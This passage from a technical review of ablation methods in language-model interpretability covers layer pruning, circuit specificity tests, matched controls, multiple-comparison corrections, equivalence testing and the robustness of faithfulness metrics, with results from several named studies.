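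Removing a layer can affect task scores and text quality separately, a dissociation of the kind described earlier. Removing certain layers caused maths and programming scores to drop sharply. In Qwen and Llama, the text near most of these drops remained largely intact, so the models were writing fluent wrong answers. Layer 2 of Qwen was one exception, where repetition rose as the scores fell. With layer 24 removed, Mistral gave a valid answer and then rambled on, but its task score didn't drop.

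The scoring rule determines whether a model loses points for rambling. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines reasoning models that have had individual weights removed, rather than whole layers. Some of these models reach the correct answer but never commit to it. The paper counts a response as correct only if it commits to a final answer, so a model's score can fall even when its mathematics is right.

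Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic without a long answer by asking 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looking only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the probability of the correct digit and how often it ranked first. Removing layers at similar depths also lowered scores on GSM8K. Errors can't accumulate over a single token, so pruning must have damaged the arithmetic itself.

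In one example, a farmer has 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day. The pruned model set up the calculation for a week's eggs correctly, but wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548). On GSM8K this looks like a failure of reasoning, though the errors were in the arithmetic. Pruning also damaged basic programming skills. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets, and one pruned model closed a square bracket with a round one.

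The accumulation of errors still matters, because long answers magnify the loss of a basic skill. If the success rate of each calculation falls from 99% to 90%, the chance of solving a problem with five calculations falls from 95% to 59%. The results on XSum fit this account. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, summaries remained mostly stable, even though the model had to generate them. A summary can still be good despite a few poorly chosen words, whereas one wrong digit usually makes the result of a calculation wrong.

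If bad formatting were the main problem, a little practice should fix it. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of pruned models on the intact models' own solutions to GSM8K training problems, then tested them on new problems:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | not reported | 11.3% |

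The large gains for Llama and Qwen suggest that the models could relearn much of what they had lost, possibly including the answer format. The remaining gaps are too large for format to explain, since the training solutions demonstrated it.

### Harder problems and longer answers

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested pruned models on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. When they pruned Qwen3-8B by Block Influence, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME24 score was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers.

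They also removed each layer in turn from s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned to reason at length, and gave it between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Almost every layer contributed, and removing one often lowered accuracy substantially. The paper illustrates this with the last nine layers, which are in the part of the network that the 2024 studies had found easiest to prune. Small differences between layers mean little, since one AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

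The intact models did better when they had more tokens to think with, but s1.1-7B with two layers missing stopped improving or got worse, partly because its answers got caught in loops. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. Removing one layer, chosen by Block Influence, raised the share of looping answers from 30% to 83% in s1.1-7B and from 10% to 40% in Qwen3-8B. Removing two layers made all of Qwen3-8B's answers loop.

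Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops but didn't restore the intact models' accuracy. In one example, the correct method starts from the prime number 17. Before fine-tuning, the pruned model found 17 and then repeated a single line about it. After fine-tuning, it wrote a fluent solution that started from 11 and gave the wrong answer. Loops may account for some of the lost accuracy, because fine-tuning helped considerably when two or three layers were missing, but they can't account for all of it.

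Wang, Lyu and colleagues also tried to stop the loops by penalising repeated tokens during generation. In Qwen3-8B with one layer removed, the strongest penalty cut accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the penalty also makes the model less likely to reuse the digits and symbols that a calculation needs.

### Different measures select different layers

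Researchers who want to prune a model need to predict which layers it can spare. Garcia compared Block Influence with a measure based on the model's output. This second measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after swapping the weights of two layers. If the swap hardly changes the output, one of the two layers is a candidate for removal.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the two measures agreed on the importance of the outermost layers, with a correlation of 0.96. They disagreed about which middle layers to remove first, with a rank correlation of only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The outermost layers are so much more important than the rest that almost any measure will identify them. Agreement about them doesn't help with pruning, because nobody would remove those layers anyway.

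The disagreement had practical consequences, but not always in the same direction:

| Layers removed from GPT-2 medium | Rise in perplexity, Block Influence | Rise in perplexity, exchange measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 109.1% | 52.4% |

Block Influence performed poorly partly because it tended to select layers close together. When Garcia required the removed layers to be at least four apart, removing five layers chosen by Block Influence raised perplexity by 43.7%, less than removing five chosen by the exchange measure, with or without the same rule. The exchange measure still did better when two to four layers were removed.

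Layers that make only small changes to the stream can also be essential. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers 2, 3 and 5, which were selected using Block Influence, raised perplexity by 489.5%, while removing three random layers raised it by 40.4%. Men and colleagues had found Block Influence better than the alternatives they tried on Llama 2, so its reliability evidently varies between models. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the objective used to select layers also substantially affected which ones looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models.

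### Repair changes which layers are best to remove

The measures above score layers in an unrepaired model, but in practice engineers often repair a model after removing layers, to compensate for the missing ones. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested whether this affects which layers should be removed. They divided four models into groups of one or two layers and removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), producing about 53,000 pruned models.

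Without repair, removing two nearby groups usually did more harm than the sum of removing each alone. The extra harm shrank as the groups got farther apart, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. The interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced each missing layer's output with its average, so it didn't come from using zeros. When four or more groups were removed, the best choice was always to split the removals between two or three parts of the network. Removing one continuous block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than the best split.

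They then repaired each model without further training. For each run of missing layers, the method fits a matrix that transforms the output of the last MLP block before the run, so that the residual stream is as close as possible to what the missing layers would have produced. One matrix can approximate the combined effect of several neighbouring layers, so taking them out together does much less harm. With this repair, the best choice of layers to remove became a single run, or one long run and a shorter one elsewhere.

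These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed:

| Layers removed | Repaired | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 |
| Best set without repair | no | 84.2 |
| Same set | yes | 44.1 |
| Block whose input and output are most similar | yes | 94.0 |
| Best set with repair | yes | 35.1 |

At the largest removals tested, choosing the best set first and repairing it afterwards gave a perplexity 5% to 33% above the best possible. Choosing a block by how similar its input and output are, as an existing repair method does, gave a perplexity 11% to 189% above the best possible. In one setting, Su and colleagues found that the similarity method's choice was among the most accurate on multiple-choice tests, although its perplexity was 79% higher than that of a set chosen with repair in mind.

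### A removable layer can still be doing something

As with heads and neurons, a layer may contribute something even if removing it leaves the score unchanged, for example because self-repair hides its loss. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers and measured the effect on the computations of every later layer. Nearly all layers seemed to matter for the token the model was about to predict, but layers in the second half of the network depended very little on one another.

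This helps explain the early pruning results. If each late layer makes its own adjustment to the prediction, removing one layer loses its adjustment but leaves the other layers working almost normally. The model can lose several adjustments and still rank the right option highest on a multiple-choice question, but it may need one of them to produce an exact answer.

Successful repair isn't evidence that a layer did nothing, either. When Su and colleagues replaced a run of layers with a matrix, the matrix had to reproduce part of what those layers did. In Gromov and colleagues' study, the healed models that kept their MMLU scores had been trained further after losing layers. Their scores show that a shorter model can learn to do without those layers, but not whether the original model used them.

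## Does a drop in a task's score show that a component serves that task?

A task's score can drop even if the ablated component doesn't specifically serve that task. The ablation may have damaged the model in general, as when disabling any of 1,560 transistors in the chip Jonas and Kording studied stopped all three games. The component may do something that many unrelated tasks need. Or it may handle the test's format, such as lettered answers, rather than the ability the test is meant to measure. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, therefore treats a large drop after zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads' whole output.

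Sometimes the drop doesn't come from the component the researcher meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small. An attention block joins its heads' outputs end to end, then multiplies the result by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication, when every number in the slice already mixed contributions from all the heads. On a copying task, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

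### A head that finds the right letter

The effect of removing a component can depend on the test's format. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one by one, starting from the end. They compared the exam benchmark MMLU, where the model has to give the letter of the right option, with six tests of knowledge and common sense that score the full text of each answer. Scores on the six tests fell steadily, while the MMLU score hardly changed until one particular layer was removed, and then it collapsed.

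Bick and colleagues took the shortest model that still did well on MMLU and removed all but one head from each of its last two layers, numbered 16 and 17. They then removed the remaining heads too:

| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Six knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| One in each | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |

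Without either head, the model does no better than guessing. The head in layer 16 gathers the content of each option onto the last token of its line. At the end of the prompt, the head in layer 17 then attends most to the line with the right answer and so retrieves its letter. Neither head is specific to exams. When the full model had to look up a number in a list of 20 word–number pairs, removing the layer 16 head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the layer 17 head lowered it to 62%.

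One head could matter this much only because the pruning had removed its alternatives. Bick and colleagues also removed heads from the full model, choosing those that mattered most for looking up numbers. Removing ten lowered the MMLU score from 68.1% to 61.9%, and removing 20 lowered it to 38.1%. Removing 20 lowered the score on the six knowledge tests only from 68.5% to 64.8%. This is better evidence of a dissociation than the table, where the knowledge scores had little room to fall because they were already close to the 33% or so expected from guessing.

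The same questions can also give different results in different formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, removing 20 heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% when the researchers scored the likelihood of each answer. In a chat version where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.3%.

Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU mainly measures retrieval from the prompt in these models, and that a model can do well on it with limited knowledge. The ablations support the first claim insofar as they show that a model can fail MMLU just because it can't connect an answer to its letter. The second claim is weaker, because the pruned model chose the right option on two thirds of the questions, which it could hardly do without knowing a lot about the subjects. It may have done badly on the other tests because it had lost the late layers that help turn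 knowledge into exact words.

The finding may also explain why MMLU scores collapsed suddenly when Gromov and colleagues pruned layers. The last block they removed before each collapse may have contained retrieval heads of this kind.

### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, ARC-Easy, and ARC-Challenge.

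They used two methods related to attribution patching to find circuits. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that divides credit for the output among each layer's components, one layer at a time. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

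Their measure of necessity compares this with the ablation of a random set of other components, of the same number and types:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

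Suppose intact accuracy on addition is 100%. Ablating the addition circuit lowers it to 40%, ablating the control to 90%, and ablating another task's circuit to 42% on average. Necessity is 0.5, which looks high, but the specificity gap is only 2 points.

Li and Subramani ran the experiment twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. Reuse is the average share of each example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

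| Circuit made of | Search method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered its score barely more than ablating another task's circuit. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for circuits of neurons.

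The circuits have little specificity because those for different tasks overlap so much. Overlap here is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task overlapped by only 0.23. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG produced identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic.

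Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Every EAP-IG circuit at this level contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and the addition circuits contain all or nearly all of them. Removing that much of a model would probably ruin almost any task. The gap may therefore be only 0.7 points partly because both ablations reduce accuracy to near its floor, leaving little room for a difference. The necessity scores for these circuits are also doubtful, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to make a control of the same size and type.

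Li and Subramani ran a further experiment that is less prone to this problem. They took a stricter version of each circuit, keeping only components that appeared for every example, and ablated only those that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Ablating these exclusive components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

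### Too coarse or too fine

Li and Subramani conclude that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and can represent many features at once, so two tasks may use the same block for different purposes, and ablating the whole block would then harm both. Circuits of neurons separate the tasks better, but Li and Subramani find them too fine to describe a task as a whole, because different examples of one task use mostly different neurons.

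Results from IOI suggest what the few shared units may do. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also made circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few active features. Ablating the 256 features shared by most IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

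The neuron-level results are harder to interpret because neurons that respond to the wording of the addition prompts could have a large specificity gap even if they do no arithmetic. Testing the same circuit on sums in a different format would distinguish these neurons from ones that do arithmetic.

Li and Subramani suggest that a model may reuse general routines, which could help it generalise to new tasks, so shared components aren't necessarily a failure of the search. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads gave most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever the task required, including digits in addition and names in IOI.

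They warn that editing a component's weights to correct one behaviour may alter others that depend on it. The experiments cover only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### How to build a matched control

A matched control estimates how much harm removing similar components would have done. It should contain the same number of components of the same type, preferably from the same layers, since models are much more sensitive to damage in some layers than in others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares heads that seem important for reasoning with an equal number of random heads from each layer. But when the experiment removed 512 heads, the selected heads made up most of some late layers, so the control had to include some of them.

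Researchers can also match components by how they behave before any ablation. *ObserverBench* (2026) pairs each selected head with one from the same layer that shares its keys and values, attends about as selectively and has an output of similar size. The matching does not use the damage each head's ablation causes, because matching on that would remove the difference being tested.

One random set is not enough, because it may happen to include an important component, as some of Xu's evidently did. With many sets, the researcher can calculate

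p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that did at least as much harm as the chosen components. A small p means that random components would rarely do so much damage.

Huang compared the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying a repeated sequence of words with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the same layers. Ablating the five heads one at a time lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop for the random sets was 0.051 nats, and none reached 0.412, so p was 1/1,001.

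This result shows that the heads matter more for copying than other heads at the same depth do. They may also matter for other tasks, because the control only compares different components on the same task. If ablating the control components lowers the score nearly as much as ablating the chosen ones, the drop is weak evidence that the chosen components are especially important for the task.

Removing randomly chosen components as a control can even do more damage than removing the targeted ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads of a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 heads did no significant harm, but removing random heads did. The ranking had evidently missed the heads that the model relied on.

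### How to read a table of ablations by tasks

To test specificity, researchers need to measure every ablation on every task. Here is a made-up example, with each number showing the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Ablated | Addition | IOI | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 60 | 5 | 8 |
| IOI circuit | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Multiple-choice circuit | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Matched random components | 5 | 3 | 6 |

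Reading down a column shows which ablation harms a task most. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is a comparison of this kind. For IOI it is 35 − (5 + 4)/2 = 30.5 points. Ablating the IOI circuit harms all three tasks about equally, as its row shows, so the circuit is not specific to IOI despite the large gap. The gap is large only because the other two ablations do little harm to IOI. A circuit should pass both comparisons before anyone calls it specific, as the addition circuit does here.

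Comparisons along a row have a weakness of their own, because tasks differ in how far their scores can fall. It helps to express each drop as a share of the available room:

share lost = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − chance score)

This still fails if the model can barely do the task. Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on Boolean logic, where guessing gives 50%, so we could learn little about its Boolean logic from ablations. A continuous metric such as log probability can still change, but the changes may not reflect any real ability.

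Huang tests specificity by subtracting the five heads' effect on simple sums from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then did a larger run with 500 examples, following a plan fixed in advance, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The larger run again found that the heads matter for copying, but it didn't show that they are specific to it. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even when intact, so a task it could do would have made a better comparison.

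Which explanations the table can rule out depends on its columns. Loss on ordinary text would show whether the damage is general, scores on unrelated tasks would show whether other tasks also use the component, and scores on the same questions in another format would show whether the component serves the format.

### Do more metrics produce more false findings?

Testing many components on several metrics can produce false positives if researchers report every result that passes the usual 5% threshold. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on five metrics makes 720 tests. If no head had an effect, 5% of the tests, or 36, would still be expected to look significant. The metrics are also related, since they all come from the same logits, so one chance fluctuation can appear in several of them, and agreement between them on the same prompts is not independent confirmation.

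*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces this error with a language model that has random weights. Several patterns in the model's activity correlate with whether a film review is positive, though the model has learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but according to the paper, other false findings survive correction because an effect can be larger than chance would produce and still no larger than in a random network.

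The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 720 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00007, which keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%. This threshold is strict, and no result can meet it if the experiment has too few controls. With 1,000 random sets as controls, p can't be lower than about 0.001, so the researcher would need at least 14,399 sets.

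The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the probability of any. The researcher sorts the m values of p from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and then reports the first k results. If 100 of the 720 tests have p below 0.0069, all 100 pass, and about five of them may be false. That is often acceptable when the aim is to choose components for further study. The study of the gene-activity model used this method on 95 tests, and 63 remained significant.

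*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) called for correcting for multiple comparisons when researchers test whether several connections in a circuit are unnecessary. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey by statisticians, still lists methods for testing thousands of neurons as work to be done. Without correction, testing the 229,376 MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B on one metric at a 5% significance level would produce about 11,500 false positives if none had an effect.

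A researcher who chooses one primary metric before looking at the results needs only 144 tests for the 144 heads, with about seven false positives expected. The other four metrics can still suggest what a head does, as long as the researcher presents those results as exploratory. They are worth keeping because accuracy alone would have missed most of the effects of OLMoE's S-inhibition heads.

Testing the chosen components again on new prompts is often better than correcting a long list of results for multiple comparisons. If the search suggests five heads, testing each on new prompts with one metric takes five tests, with only 0.25 expected false positives. *ObserverBench* follows this approach. It ranks 784 heads by where they attend, ablates the top 32 one at a time, selects eight, and compares those eight with matched controls on 256 new prompts. Ablating the selected heads lowered the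 model's margin much more than ablating the controls did. However, new prompts from the same template can't show that a result holds for other wordings.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. Asiaee also recommends testing two sets of components on the same prompts and analysing the difference in their scores on each prompt, which usually varies less than either score.

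### How to support a claim of no effect

Calling a circuit specific to a task implies that ablating it does little to other tasks. A non-significant effect on those tasks can't establish this, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the harm. Conversely, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will differ significantly from zero.

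An equivalence test instead checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests whether the true effect is above −δ and below +δ. This amounts to checking whether the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

In Garcia's WinoGrande test of Qwen3-8B, removing layer 17 led to a net gain of one correct answer in 500. Suppose the ablation corrected 26 answers and spoiled 25. The 90% interval for the change would then run from about −2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, which would support a claim of no effect with a margin of 3 points, but not 2.

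Whether two results count as equivalent can therefore depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of model designs by their loss. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could get either answer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) instead sets its margin of 0.03 at twice the separately measured variation between the best three layers.

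If researchers have no good reason to choose a particular margin, they can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. In the WinoGrande example, that would be about 2.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a figure rules out only larger effects. Whether a loss of up to 2.5 points is small enough to ignore depends on what the model is for.

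## Can one faithfulness score validate a circuit?

One faithfulness score can't validate a circuit. A high score shows that the components in the circuit can produce roughly the right output when a researcher ablates everything else in one particular way. The circuit may still lack components that the full model uses, or include unnecessary ones.

The test is an ablation study turned inside out, because the researcher keeps the components under study and ablates the rest. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on every head outside the circuit. They calculated a separate average for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. They left the MLP blocks alone. They then compared the logit difference that remained with the full model's, and judged the circuit by three criteria:

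- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- Completeness means that the circuit contains all the components the model uses for the task.
- Minimality means that the circuit contains no components that are irrelevant to the task.

A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. The whole model is faithful and complete, but not minimal. An IOI circuit without the backup name movers could be faithful but incomplete. A researcher can detect this by removing the regular name movers from both the circuit and the full model. The full model will still do the task fairly well because its backups take over, but the circuit won't because it has no backups.

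A thorough test of completeness would repeat this for every subset of the circuit, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested samples. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

Researchers now usually express faithfulness on a normalised scale. For a metric m, such as the logit difference,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

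where M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 (or 100%) means that it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio m(C) / m(M), which gives the same result if the fully ablated model has a logit difference of zero.

### How a wrong circuit can score 100%

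Suppose four heads contribute 2, 1, 1 and −1 to a model's logit difference of 3, which falls to 0 when all four are ablated. A circuit that omits only the negative head has a logit difference of 4 and scores 133%. A circuit that also omits one of the heads that contribute 1 has a logit difference of 3 and scores exactly 100%, even though it is missing half of the heads.

Errors can also cancel across prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other, both average 4, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by 3 on each prompt.

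A faithfulness score also depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt's percentage is 500%.

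### The IOI circuit under different tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much these choices matter for a real circuit. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The published IOI circuit had scored 87% in its original test, and they retested it in several ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
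|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) outside the circuit instead of whole heads (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher with each increase |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Substantially higher |

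When they ablated connections and respected the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They found this especially concerning because this test best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had specified their circuit by its connections and positions. The score also depended on the prompts, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence rather than second.

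Scores for individual prompts varied widely even with the same method. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and advised researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

They conclude more broadly that a score describes a circuit together with an ablation method. They show this with a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known, because a compiler wrote its weights from a program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information in place, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it and the model fails.

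The paper that introduced ACDC treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, but tested three search methods based on resample ablation. None of them fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the connections needed under resample ablation as correct, and made all three methods work on connections, the methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The earlier failures came at least partly from using one type of ablation to define the circuit and another to search for it.

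In the IOI task, a researcher must likewise decide whether the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if it should, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

### Two scores from one benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argued in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that researchers were using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help the model do a task, while others wanted to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make the model worse. The benchmark has a score for each purpose.

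Both scores start from the normalised faithfulness f, with the logit difference as the metric. A search method has to supply circuits of many sizes, and Cₖ is its circuit with a proportion k of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Suppose one method finds mainly helpful components, so that f is about 1.3 at nearly every size, while another also finds harmful ones, and f is about 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9), and the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.3). CMD therefore penalises the circuit that scored 133% in the example above, but it can't detect the problem with the one that scored exactly 100%, because it also uses only the logit difference.

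Mueller and colleagues measured f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimated the areas from those points. They tested search methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a small model to do IOI with a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections above the rest. A score of 0.5 on this check is chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives some of the results for IOI. EAP applies attribution patching to connections, without averaging gradients as EAP-IG does.

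| Search method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Recovery of the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP with matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

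Across tasks and models, the first kind of EAP-IG generally did best on both CPR and CMD. A method that learns which connections to keep was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, as expected, since it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour. Circuits made of whole components did poorly because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

Real patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, although attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

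Part of the ranking reflects how the benchmark tests circuits. It replaces activations on the ablated connections with activations from matched prompts, which favours search methods that do the same. In GPT-2 small, EAP with mean ablation had a far worse CMD than EAP with matched prompts. It was slightly better at recovering the planted circuit, though, and also beat the overall winner on that test. This is only one case, but it shows that the method with the best CMD needn't be the best at finding a known mechanism.

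### Different circuits for the same task

Several different circuits can also have high faithfulness scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences mean the model is doing different things. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word was in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

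The circuits differed a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either one. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

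To check that the test could detect a functional difference, the researchers also built a task with two rules. Small transformers had to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a token at the start. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on MLP blocks. In those six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the word-frequency result probably reflects a shared mechanism. The word-frequency result covers models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and a smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

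In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on whether the test kept whole components or only individual connections. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Tested this way, the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B gave an accuracy of about 97%. Keeping only the selected connections gave about 12%. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points.

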